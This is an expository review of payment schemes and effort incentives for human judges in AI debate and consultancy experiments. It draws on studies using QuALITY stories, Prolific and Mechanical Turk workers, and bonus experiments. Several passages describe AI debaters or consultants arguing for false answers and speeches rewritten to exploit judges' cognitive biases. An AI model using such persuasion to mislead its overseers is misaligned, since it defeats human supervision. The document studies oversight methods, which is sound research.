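# Payment schemes and effort incentives for human judges in AI debate experiments

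## What debate judges do and why their pay matters

Debate is a procedure for getting reliable answers from experts whom nobody fully trusts. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and gives a verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater makes a false claim, an equally able opponent has an incentive to expose it, and the judge can then reach a correct answer that he or she could not have found alone.

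Since 2022, several research groups have hired human judges to test whether this works. The experimenters decide how much to pay the judges, what to pay them for and how closely to check their work, and any of these decisions can affect the results.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the usual comparison for debate, which they call consultancy. The judge hears a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time, without the judge knowing when. This even split is artificial, but it means that a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, no better than chance. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters who cannot tell true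 answers from false ones will train the model to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the related point that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer in everyday use is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

### The hidden story

A test of debate needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone but whose answers the experimenter knows. The standard solution is to give the debaters a text and keep it from the judge.

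Most of the early experiments took their texts from *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read each text in full (up to 6,000 words, mostly old science fiction) and write four-option questions about it. One group of annotators then answered with no time limit, while another had 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text. The questions that most of the hurried group got wrong form the hard subset, about half of the 6,737 questions. Debate experiments draw on this subset and usually keep only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one.

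Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had writers argue for the correct and wrong answers to a question about what clearly showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The correct answer is that he did not expect to count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a bar. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The argument for the bar quotes Si's surprise when a woman recognises his space pin. The argument for the banquet quotes his indifference to a higher standard of living and his wish for something more tangible than a watch. Both arguments quote the story accurately, and on those quotations alone the wrong answer looks quite defensible.

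For this reason the experimenter needs an answer key, a record of the answers that count as correct. In QuALITY, the key is a majority vote among the question's writer and the annotators who read the whole text. This key is good but not perfect. When Pang and colleagues had new readers read the full texts, the readers' majority answer matched the key on 89% of the hard questions. Michael and colleagues tell their judges to work out which option the question writer marked as correct, which is a slightly different task from deciding what is true. Any payment for accuracy also rewards matching the key, even where the key is wrong.

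The judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a speech could run to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation. By the end of an average debate between humans, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept this arrangement but used AI debaters and added software that marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which has long since been superseded, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI systems argue today, but they are still useful evidence about the human judges.

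Some experiments do not hide a text from the judges. Parrish and colleagues let judges look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had AI debaters argue about COVID-19 claims before judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides.

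Judges who skip the arguments can only guess about a science-fiction story they can't see, but they can judge COVID-19 claims from existing opinions, and their verdicts may look considered. Judges at home can also look up facts about topics such as supersonic aircraft, so Carro and colleagues had to ask participants not to consult the internet, books or chatbots.

### Who the judges are and what they do

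Parrish and colleagues found their judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small online tasks, many of which pay cents apiece. Prolific recruits people for research studies and lets experimenters filter them by criteria such as first language or how often earlier researchers accepted their work. Rahman and colleagues used it to screen 650 candidates down to 68, because they wanted equal numbers of mainstream and sceptical judges. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people on Prolific and kept 507 responses. Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and kept 21 after a training week and a filtering week. Michael and colleagues used 19 employees of New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team and six members of the research team, who served as both debaters and judges.

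Freelancers from the marketplace Upwork wrote the QuALITY questions and the arguments that Parrish and colleagues tested.

| Experiment | Judges | What the judge reads | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Two short arguments with quotations, plus the story, for 90 seconds | Pick an answer, then see at once whether it was right |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | An exchange of about 1,000 words | State a probability each round, comment or ask questions, decide when to stop |
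| Khan and colleagues | 21 vetted annotators | Three rounds, at most 900 words | State confidence in 5% steps and explain the verdict in writing; in some sessions, question the debaters |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 Prolific participants | Three rounds, about 11 minutes in all | Judge before and after, question the debaters, justify the final verdict |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 Prolific participants | Three rounds, about 100 words a speech | Judge before and after, with an attention check in between |

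The sessions differ in length, but the judges' overall commitment differs more. The annotators hired by Khan and colleagues answered 24 practice questions and 24 filtering questions, then a main batch of 47 spread over four weeks. Each participant in the study by Carro and colleagues judged a single question. Whatever the hourly rate, judges who expect weeks of further work have more reason to keep up their standards than judges who take part only once.

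Effort here means the time and attention a judge spends beyond the minimum needed to submit a verdict. That minimum is often very low. Judges working for Parrish and colleagues could choose an option and submit it as soon as the timer started. Khan and colleagues required a written explanation, which raises the minimum somewhat because a judge who has read nothing will struggle to write one. Experimenters can't observe effort directly, so they commonly measure time on the page instead, but this doesn't distinguish careful reading from leaving the tab open while doing something else.

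### What a wrong verdict can mean

A judge's wrong answer is evidence about how well debate works only if the procedure failed, either because the honest debater could not expose a false claim or because the judge could not follow the rebuttal. An answer can also be scored as wrong because the question was too hard, the answer key was mistaken, or the judge did not try.

Comparing debate with consultancy deals with part of this problem. If the experimenter assigns questions at random, hard questions and faulty answer keys should lower accuracy by about the same amount in both procedures. Differences in effort are less likely to cancel out, because the procedure can change how hard judges work. A debate judge has two cases to check against each other, while a consultancy judge has only one but must think of questions that would reveal whatever the consultant is hiding. It is not obvious which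 job people would put less effort into.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fraction *e* of verdicts come from judges who read properly and are right with probability *a*, while the rest come from judges who pick without reading and are right half the time. Then

observed accuracy = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × ½ = ½ + *e* × (*a* − ½).

Careless verdicts are right half the time under both procedures if the experimenter randomises which side each debater takes and has the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose careful judges would reach 85% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy. If 80% of verdicts are careful under both procedures, the experimenter observes 78% and 70%, so a real advantage of ten points shrinks to eight. If 60% are careful in debate and 90% in consultancy, the experimenter observes 71% and 72.5%, and consultancy appears slightly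 better. Carelessness makes a real difference harder to detect even when it is equal across procedures, and when it is unequal it can also reverse the difference or create a false one.

An inattentive judge who reads the opening statements but skips the rebuttals may do worse than a coin flip if the dishonest debater opens well.

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of human consultancies, and this ten-point gap is one of the main pieces of evidence for debate. If careful judges reached 84% under both procedures, about three in ten consultancy verdicts would have to be pure guesses for differences in effort alone to explain the gap. That seems unlikely among the study's 19 judges, who were colleagues and knew the project, but it would be harder to rule out among anonymous workers on a piece rate. The study did find that an inattentive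 judge contributed to 38% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 20% of those in consultancies. Because debate judges made fewer mistakes overall, these shares come to roughly 6% of all debate verdicts and 5% of all consultancy verdicts.

Pay can differ between procedures even when an experiment isn't designed to test it. Carro and colleagues adjusted their rates as they learned how long each task took, and judges earned an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate condition. There is no particular evidence that this difference affected the verdicts. But because the two groups differed in both what they earned and what they read, comparing their accuracy cannot separate the effects of the two.

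### What pay can change

Pay can affect who takes part, how hard they work and how honestly they report their confidence. Experimenters often discuss all three effects as "incentives", which causes confusion because a payment scheme can improve one without changing the others.

The wage and the entry requirements determine who becomes a judge. A low rate may put off fluent readers with better options and leave people who rush to make the task worth their time. A qualification test narrows the group further. When Parrish and colleagues paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers to take a reading test, 249 passed, and 194 of those went on to judge. The accuracy of judges selected this way depends on whom the test let through as well as on the debates.

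The form of payment affects how hard judges work. A judge on a fixed fee per task earns more per hour by finishing sooner. A judge on an hourly wage has no reason to rush, but no financial reason to concentrate either. A bonus for each correct verdict motivates only those judges who believe that reading more closely will improve their chances. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of score and relied on a leaderboard to motivate them.

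Many experimenters ask judges for a probability as well as a choice, since an overseer would want to treat a verdict held at 55% differently from one held at 95%. A bonus for correct verdicts doesn't reward judges for reporting that probability honestly. A judge who is 70% sure earns the same bonus after writing 70 or 95, and may prefer to look decisive. Some formulas do reward honest probabilities, but they are harder to explain, and a judge who misunderstands the formula may respond to it in the wrong way.

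If accuracy rises after a wage increase, the same people may be reading more carefully, or better readers may have signed up. To separate these effects, experimenters need to recruit people first and then randomly assign them to different pay schemes, which debate researchers have seldom done. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested payments for response quality in a related oversight task with 192 Prolific participants, and described the effectiveness of such incentives as understudied in this context.

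An experimenter must first set the base wage and the bonus for a correct verdict, considering the evidence from randomised experiments on whether bonuses raise effort or accuracy at all. The next decisions are how to pay judges for stating their confidence or declining to answer, and how to limit how much they read and how long they take. Studies without an answer key, the situation debate is ultimately meant for, need another basis for payment. The experimenter also needs checks that judges read the material, rules for excluding those who do not, and a pilot to test the scheme before the main experiment. Even a successful pilot does not show whether people hired for an afternoon behave like overseers with a real stake in the answer.

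## Setting the base wage and the bonus for a correct verdict

Economists have a simple way to think about how carefully a judge will read. Suppose that effort *e* gives the judge a probability *p*(*e*) of a correct verdict. More effort raises *p*, though each extra minute usually helps less than the one before. Effort also has a cost *c*(*e*), which includes tedium and whatever else the judge could be doing with the time. With base pay *w* and an accuracy bonus *b*, the judge can expect to come out ahead by

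*w* + *b* × *p*(*e*) − *c*(*e*).

The judge keeps reading until another minute would add less to the expected bonus than the judge thinks that minute is worth. If a minute spent rereading the rebuttals would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 75%, a 40-cent bonus means the rereading adds 2 cents to the judge's expected pay. A judge who values that minute at more than 2 cents will submit the verdict without rereading.

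Base pay doesn't affect this comparison, because the judge receives it either way, but it does affect whether people take the job. So the textbook advice is to set the base high enough to recruit judges and the bonus high enough to make them read.

This neat separation holds only when the judge has a fixed number of debates to get through. On a marketplace where the next task is always waiting, time spent on one debate is time not spent earning the next base payment. A judge who wants the highest hourly income will stop at the time *t* where

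*b* × *p*′(*t*) = (*w* + *b* × *p*(*t*)) / *t*,

that is, where one more second of reading adds to the expected bonus only as much as an average second of work earns. A higher base payment per task raises the right-hand side, so the judge stops sooner.

Debate experiments usually offer two answers, so a judge who guesses at random still earns the bonus half the time. If the bonus is *b* and a judge who reads the debate is right with probability *p*, reading adds only *b* × (*p* − ½) to the expected bonus per task. Even a judge who is always right earns only twice as many bonuses per task as a guesser, so if careful reading takes more than twice as long as guessing, no accuracy bonus can make it pay better by the hour. The experimenter then has to limit the number of tasks, fine judges for errors, or catch the guessers.

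### Fifteen cents plus forty

Parrish and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk judges 15 cents a task and another 40 cents for a correct answer. They kept the base low and the bonus large to discourage guessing.

The experiment compared three versions of the task, in which judges saw the story alone, the story with quotations picked by the two writers, or the story with both the quotations and the written arguments. Each judge did all three versions in a random order, without seeing the same question twice, and three judges answered each question. Judges could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. When it ran out, the text disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. A missing answer counted as wrong, so guessing was better than running out of time.

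Parrish and colleagues calculated the wage by assuming that a judge takes 90 seconds per task and gets 65% right. Such a judge expects 15 + 0.65 × 40 = 41 cents per task, or $16.40 an hour. A judge who guesses expects 15 + 0.5 × 40 = 35 cents per task. Taking enough care to raise accuracy from 50% to 65% therefore earns a judge an average of 6 cents more per task. A judge who guesses and takes 20 seconds per task would make about $63 an hour if tasks were unlimited and nobody checked.

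The number of tasks was limited, and the researchers used attention checks to remove judges who weren't trying. But the limit alone gives judges little reason to read carefully. Over 100 tasks, a careful judge makes $41 in two and a half hours, while a guesser makes $35 in about 33 minutes. The careful judge spends nearly two more hours to earn an extra $6, or about $3 an hour.

Dropping the base and paying 63 cents for each correct answer would have improved the incentive modestly. The careful judge would still expect 41 cents and the guesser would expect 31.5, so the reward for care would rise from 6 cents to 9.5. But an unlucky judge could work for some time and earn nothing. To bring the guesser's expected pay to zero while keeping the careful judge at 41 cents, the experimenters would have had to pay $1.37 for each correct answer and charge $1.37 for each wrong one, and few people would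 accept a small online task on those terms.

The judges don't seem to have behaved like the guesser in this calculation. After starting the clock, they used a median of 57 of their 90 seconds when they had the arguments, 54 with only quotations and 69 with only the story. Perhaps they stopped when further reading no longer helped, since judges who spent longer on average were not significantly more accurate.

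Accuracy was highest when judges had the quotations without the arguments. In a follow-up survey, judges who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of the 91 people who replied, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped reading them partway through.

In the model's terms, reading the arguments took effort and did not improve accuracy, so skipping them was a sensible response to the bonus. An accuracy bonus rewards a correct verdict however the judge reaches it, so a judge with another source of information may do best to ignore the debate. This is a problem for experimenters who want to know how well attentive readers judge debates. It is less of a problem when the story stays hidden, because the debaters' speeches are then the judge's only source of information.

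The pay is probably not to blame for the negative result, since the same judges on the same terms did benefit from the quotations.

The writers also earned 10 cents each time a judge chose their argument for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one. Five judges from a separate pilot group read each argument, so a misleading argument could earn its writer up to $2.50. If those judges had guessed, strong and weak arguments for the same answer would have earned the same on average. Paying judges too little to judge carefully can therefore also weaken debaters' incentive to argue well.

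### A full wage with a small bonus, or none

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid judges almost entirely through the base wage. Their AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side's later speeches rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for instance by adding jargon or padding. Each participant judged one debate for $4.50, or $18 an hour for the expected 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

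Under this scheme, a judge who goes from 50% to 80% accuracy can expect to earn 15 cents more, or about 3% of what a guesser expects to earn. If that takes ten minutes of extra attention, the judge earns 90 cents an hour for it. Someone who left ten minutes early could earn $3 in that time at the study's own rate. The interface made participants wait at each speech, so they couldn't simply click through, but they could wait without reading.

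There are decent reasons to keep the bonus small anyway. A bonus shows participants that their goal is to find the culprit, not to reward the better speaker, and 50 cents may do this about as well as $5. A small bonus is also fairer. Liu and colleagues found that the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Participants assigned a debate in which the false accusation had been rewritten were therefore less likely to earn the bonus, through no fault of their own. With 50 cents at stake, that shift costs them about 4 cents on average. If most of their pay had depended on the verdict, the researchers would have been cutting participants' wages for being misled by rewriting that the researchers themselves had introduced.

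The drawback is that the result is weak evidence about judges with a strong reason to get the answer right. Low effort could bias the measured effect of jargon in either direction. People who guess at random aren't swayed by jargon, so guessing would make the effect look too small, but people who skim may go by tone and length, which would make it look too large. Randomly assigning some participants a larger bonus could have shown which was happening.

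Khan and colleagues paid judges a flat $35 an hour, with no accuracy bonus, through training, filtering and the main experiment. The judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, so wages came to more than $35,000, or at least $5.40 a judgement. That is about 13 times the 41 cents that the judge in the earlier calculation expected.

A flat hourly wage does not itself reward concentration, so the incentive has to come from the prospect of further work. A thousand hours of work, less some for the people who left after filtering, would have paid each of the 21 regular judges roughly $1,500. Judges who thought they would lose the job for careless work therefore had far more than 40 cents at stake.

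Another advantage of the flat wage was that it didn't reveal which verdicts were correct. Khan and colleagues wanted to learn how people judge questions when nobody can tell them the answer, so they stopped giving judges feedback on their accuracy after the training week. A bonus paid after each correct verdict would have provided that feedback. When Parrish and colleagues showed judges their results immediately, accuracy rose by about four points between a judge's first ten tasks and last ten, possibly because judges learned which strategies worked. An experimenter can avoid giving feedback by adding up the bonuses and paying them at the end, though a delayed reward may motivate people less.

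Khan and colleagues, who paid their judges a flat wage, read the transcripts and the judges' written explanations for all 161 wrong verdicts in the main experiment. They listed inattention as a cause of 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. Since judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, inattention contributed to an error in about 3% of all debate verdicts and 2% of all consultancy verdicts. The true rate of inattention must be somewhat higher, because the count leaves out careless judges who happened to pick the right answer. Still, these figures suggest that well-paid judges can work carefully without a bonus. They don't show how much of this was due to the wage, since the researchers had also dropped people who wrote poor explanations or often disagreed with the others.

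A flat wage is probably better for a long study with a small group of judges, because the experimenter can get to know each judge's work and stop hiring those who do it badly. Hundreds of strangers who each judge one debate have no future work to lose. In that case a bonus costs little to add, though a 50-cent bonus serves more to show judges that accuracy matters than to give them a financial reason to try harder.

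### Deductions and pay tiers

Some related experiments ask people to judge a series of AI answers, which allows other ways of paying for accuracy. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants decided whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about an image. They read the model's explanation but couldn't see the image, much like a consultancy judge. Each participant made about ten judgements and earned $2 plus performance bonuses.

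Instead of adding a sum for every correct judgement, an experimenter can start people off with a balance and deduct from it for every error. On paper this is the same contract. With a starting balance *B* and a deduction *d* over *n* tasks, a judge with accuracy *p* expects

*B* − *d* × *n* × (1 − *p*) = (*B* − *d* × *n*) + *d* × *n* × *p*,

which is a base of *B* − *dn* plus a bonus of *d* for each correct verdict. A $2 balance that falls by 20 cents per error over ten debates is identical to no base and 20 cents for each correct answer. The hope behind the deduction is psychological: people may work harder to keep money they already have than to earn the same amount.

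The two contracts give judges different incentives if the balance can run out. With a deduction of 40 cents, five errors use up the $2 balance, and a judge who guesses should expect five errors in ten debates. Judges who know their balance is gone have no financial reason to read the remaining debates. The experimenter can prevent this by choosing a deduction small enough that the balance lasts, or by not showing the balance until the end.

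Another option is to pay by tier, with a larger sum for anyone whose overall accuracy passes a threshold. This is possible in studies like *Justified or Just Convincing?* by Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), who asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether an AI model's answers to competition maths problems were correct, with 16 answers per student.

When a judge gives 16 verdicts, a tiered bonus discourages guessing much more than a bonus for each correct verdict. Suppose the tier pays $5 for at least 12 correct verdicts. A guesser has about a 4% chance of reaching 12 and so expects 19 cents, while a judge with 80% accuracy has about an 80% chance and expects $3.99. Paying the accurate judge the same expected amount through a bonus for each correct verdict would take 31 cents per verdict, and the guesser would then expect $2.49. Careful judging therefore raises the expected bonus by $3.80 with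 the tier and by $1.50 with the per-verdict bonus.

Tiers make pay depend more on luck. One in five judges with 80% accuracy misses the threshold and gets nothing extra. Judges who know they have already passed the threshold, or can no longer reach it, have no reason to keep trying, so tiers work best when judges don't see their running score. Tiers also need a fair number of verdicts from each person, because with a single debate per participant a tier is the same as an ordinary bonus.

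None of these schemes solves the problem that judges may do as well without reading the reasoning they are given. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the problem and the answer, and 80.9% when they could also read the model's reasoning. They could evidently work through much of the maths themselves, and paying such students for accuracy gives them no particular reason to read the reasoning.

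### Why the conditions should pay the same

If debate judges earn more than consultancy judges, different people may sign up for debate, and those who do may feel they owe the researcher more care. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with average pay between £10.40 and £19.63 an hour. In the table, accuracy "after" means the judges' accuracy after they read the debate or consultancy but before any group discussion.

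| Condition in the study by Carro and colleagues | Average hourly pay | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | £11.48 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | £16.93 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | £19.63 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | £17.50 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | £10.40 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

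The revised time estimates explain only part of the spread. Carro and colleagues also wanted people to turn up on time for the group sessions, and some participants received extra bonuses. The need for punctuality could explain the £17.50 for live discussions, where a late participant holds up everyone else, but not why the highest average went to a task that people did alone.

Under a fixed fee, hourly pay depends on how fast the judges work. High average hourly pay can therefore mean that the researchers were generous or that the judges hurried, which would have opposite implications for effort.

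The differences in pay may have affected the results, since the two groups with the lowest pay also improved the least. The most useful comparison is between the plain debate group and the group that later talked to two AI models, because both had read the same kind of debate when they gave the verdicts in the table. The plain debate group earned £16.93 an hour and improved by 16.3 points, while the other group earned £10.40 an hour and improved by 3.8 points.

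But this is weak evidence for an effect of pay. Based on how many people in each group changed their answers, the standard error on that 12.5-point difference is about 7 points, so the difference could well be due to chance. The plain debate group also started from an unusually low 41.3%, which left more room to improve. The effort model gives no reason to expect a large effect from a higher fixed fee, because people receive it however they answer. A higher fee could still have affected the results by changing who signed up or by creating goodwill.

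Unequal pay probably doesn't explain the gap between debate and consultancy in this study, but the researchers could have avoided this doubt.

The safest arrangement is for every judge to work under every condition on the same terms, as in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, so that the comparison is between the same people. Even so, the same rate per task can produce different hourly earnings. The judges paid 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a correct verdict were right about 68% of the time with the story alone and about 73% with the quotations, and they were also faster with the quotations. Counting only the time after they started the clock, they earned about $22 an hour with the story alone and $29 with the quotations. An hourly wage avoids this difference.

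Judges will earn more from any accuracy bonus in the condition where they are more accurate. In a study by He and colleagues, participants were 11.1 percentage points more accurate when they saw a score for the quality of the AI model's explanation, so a bonus per correct answer would have given them about one more payment in every nine judgements. A larger bonus in the harder condition could even out earnings, but it would also change how much judges gain from extra effort, which the experimenter needs to hold constant. If debate makes people more willing to concentrate at the same rate of pay, that is an advantage of debate and belongs in the result.

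When each person can judge only once, the experimenter can advertise one rate for the whole study and assign people to debate or consultancy after they accept, so that nobody chooses a condition for its pay. If one task takes longer than planned, the experimenter can top up those participants' pay afterwards without telling them in advance. This keeps the hourly rate fair without affecting their effort during the task.

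## Whether bonuses raise effort and accuracy in randomised experiments

No published debate or consultancy experiment seems to have randomly assigned judges to different pay. Khan and colleagues randomised other features of their experiment, including which questions each judge saw under each procedure, the order of the questions and the order of the two answers, but not pay. Evidence on whether bonuses work therefore has to come from other paid tasks, and its value for debate depends on how closely those tasks resemble judging.

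Researchers who study how people make decisions with help from AI rarely test their own pay schemes. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies with crowd workers, published up to November 2023. Fifty-two of the papers mentioned a bonus, and the researchers had mostly set its size by rule of thumb. Eight didn't mention pay. Only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and only a few of those had varied the incentives on purpose. One of these studies found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on how much people trusted a model.

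### The tasks most like judging a debate

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, come closest to the missing experiment. They hired people on Prolific by the hour to check whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate, and let them search the web. On the 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time on hourly pay alone and 68.9% with an added accuracy bonus. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of it could come from who was in each group, since the two pay schemes were tested on separate groups of raters.

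The tutorial explained to raters why fact-checking matters and asked them to put quality before quantity, which may have left less room for the bonus to improve their work. Practice seems to have mattered more than the bonus. Across all 1,918 sentences in the study, raters without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, when the pool had more experience. Part of that gain may be due to weaker raters dropping out.

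Jain and colleagues also showed one group of raters a short AI debate, in which one text argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These raters earned no bonus for accuracy and were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from raters who saw no AI output. The debate neither helped when the AI fact-checker's own rating was correct nor hurt when that rating was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored the debate. No group saw the same debates and earned a bonus for accuracy, so the experiment did not test whether a bonus would lead raters to read them.

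Recchia and colleagues had participants check an AI assistant's answers, and planned to have another AI system imitate each participant's method on new questions. They told only some participants about a £6 bonus for anyone whose method made the second system at least ten percentage points more accurate. This rewards a good way of checking rather than a lucky verdict. But the payment was a month or two away, and participants could hardly guess how another minute of work would change their chances of getting it.

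Most of the remaining experiments used simpler tasks, and some of their results appear to conflict, often because the researchers made different comparisons. A bonus might work better than no bonus even if doubling it adds nothing, and two schemes that cost the same might produce different behaviour.

### A bonus against none

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling mistakes inserted. Workers accepted the job before learning about any bonus, so the bonus couldn't affect who signed up. The researchers then offered some of them another $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those who heard nothing about a bonus, a statistically significant difference.

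A further group received the extra $1 whatever they found, and they also found 1.3 more mistakes than the group with no bonus. This is awkward for the simple model of effort, in which fixed pay affects who takes the job but not how carefully they work. Ho and colleagues explain it by what workers believe about rejection. On Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task can refuse to pay for poor work, and each refusal damages the worker's record. Workers rarely know how good their work has to be, so they choose a quality *q* that maximises

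*w* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *w* and *b* are again the base pay and the bonus, *c*(*q*) is the cost of doing work of that quality, and the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about whether the payments will arrive. If workers think that better work is less likely to be rejected, base pay acts as a bonus too, and raising it makes careful work more worthwhile.

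Ho and colleagues promised some workers their base pay if they found a single mistake. Among workers who were offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Among workers competing for the performance bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference, presumably because they already had a standard to aim for.

A debate experimenter who promises to pay every judge may remove one reason for the judges to read carefully. A bonus for accuracy can replace that reason, and it costs less than a general pay rise. In Ho and colleagues' study, the performance bonus cost 97 cents per worker including base pay, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional extra dollar.

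Gratitude may also explain why unconditional money helped, since the workers had not expected it. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues invited 800 people to look at 20 pairs of images and say whether each pair was identical. One group was paid 50 cents and another $1.50. A third group accepted the job for 50 cents and then learned that they would get an extra dollar. This third group did not perform significantly differently from the group promised $1.50 from the start, so gratitude probably wasn't the cause. Workers who could earn the extra dollar only by getting 80% of the pairs right did better than all three groups.

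Proofreading and comparing pictures are quite different from weighing two arguments. The best large experiment on judging claims is reported in *How Different Incentives Reduce Scientific Misinformation Online* (Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed each of 3,999 UK residents one Facebook-style post about science and asked how scientifically valid it was. Half of the posts were valid. They scored the answers from 1 to 6, with 6 the most accurate. Random answers would average 3.5.

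| What participants learned before answering | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.87 |
| Their rating would help later participants | 3.95 |
| About 7 in 10 earlier participants had answered correctly | 4.01 |
| A correct answer would double their fee | 4.22 |

The bonus roughly doubled participants' lead over random answering, from 0.37 points to 0.72. Mentioning how well other people had done produced a smaller but significant gain, and telling participants that others would rely on their rating had no significant effect. This matters for experimenters who hope judges will try harder if they know the research is important.

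Participants could look things up, and the bonus raised the share who reported doing so by about 4 percentage points. People who looked things up scored 0.54 points higher than those who didn't. Even if searching caused that whole difference, the extra searching would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.35-point gain from the bonus. The rest presumably came from people thinking harder about the post. This is encouraging for debate experiments with a hidden story, where judges have nothing to look up and can only think harder about the text they have.

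Two recent studies of people working with AI suggestions found different effects of performance pay on accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables of emissions data that an AI system had already filled in, and paying them for performance did not improve their accuracy. Annotators who disliked AI corrected more of its mistakes. In the experiments in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026), having money at stake made people more accurate only when they had AI advice, because they overrode the advice more often. They also asked for it less often.

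If bonuses mainly make people more willing to overrule an adviser, they might not help consultancy judges much. A judge who becomes more suspicious of everything the consultant says will catch more lies but also reject more true answers. To help, a bonus would have to make judges better at telling lies from true answers.

### A large bonus against a small one

In the best-known negative result on higher pay, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people paid more per task did more tasks but did each one no better. They also thought the work was worth more, so the extra money may not have felt generous for long. Mason and Watts didn't test an accuracy bonus, so their result doesn't show that money can't improve the quality of online work, though it is sometimes taken to mean that. Higher pay for each completed task gives people a good reason to complete more of them. Ho and colleagues suggest that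 the instructions may also have made clear how much work was enough, which would have kept higher pay from making workers more anxious about rejection.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, varied a performance bonus from 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent. The size of the bonus alone affected neither the quality of the work nor the effort people put in. But every group had a bonus, and even the smallest was four times the base pay, so the experiment can't show whether 4 cents was better than nothing.

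Changing the bonus between tasks did have an effect. People who did two similar tasks in a row worked harder and better on the second if its bonus was higher, and worse if it was lower, apparently because they compared the second bonus with the first. An experiment comparing two bonuses for debate judges should therefore offer each judge only one, because a judge whose bonus drops from 40 cents to 20 may work less carefully than one who was only ever offered 20.

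Ho and colleagues offered proofreaders a bonus of 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 on top of a 50-cent base, and compared them with a group that had no bonus. The 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. Over the whole range, proofreaders found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar, though the gains shrank as the bonus grew. Yin and colleagues may have started with bonuses already so large that raising them had little effect, which would explain their results.

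A very small bonus can worsen performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which college students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Compared with students offered no bonus, those offered a large enough bonus for correct answers did better, but those offered a tiny one did worse. One explanation, which not all psychologists accept, is that a token payment makes people see a task they were doing out of pride or interest as badly paid work.

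It's hard to say where the payments in debate experiments fall on this curve. Parrish and colleagues offered a bonus of 40 cents, more than twice the base pay, while Liu and colleagues offered 50 cents, which was 11% of the base pay. If workers judge a bonus as a proportion of base pay, the first should have been large enough to notice and the second might not have been. If they judge it by the absolute amount, the two bonuses were much the same.

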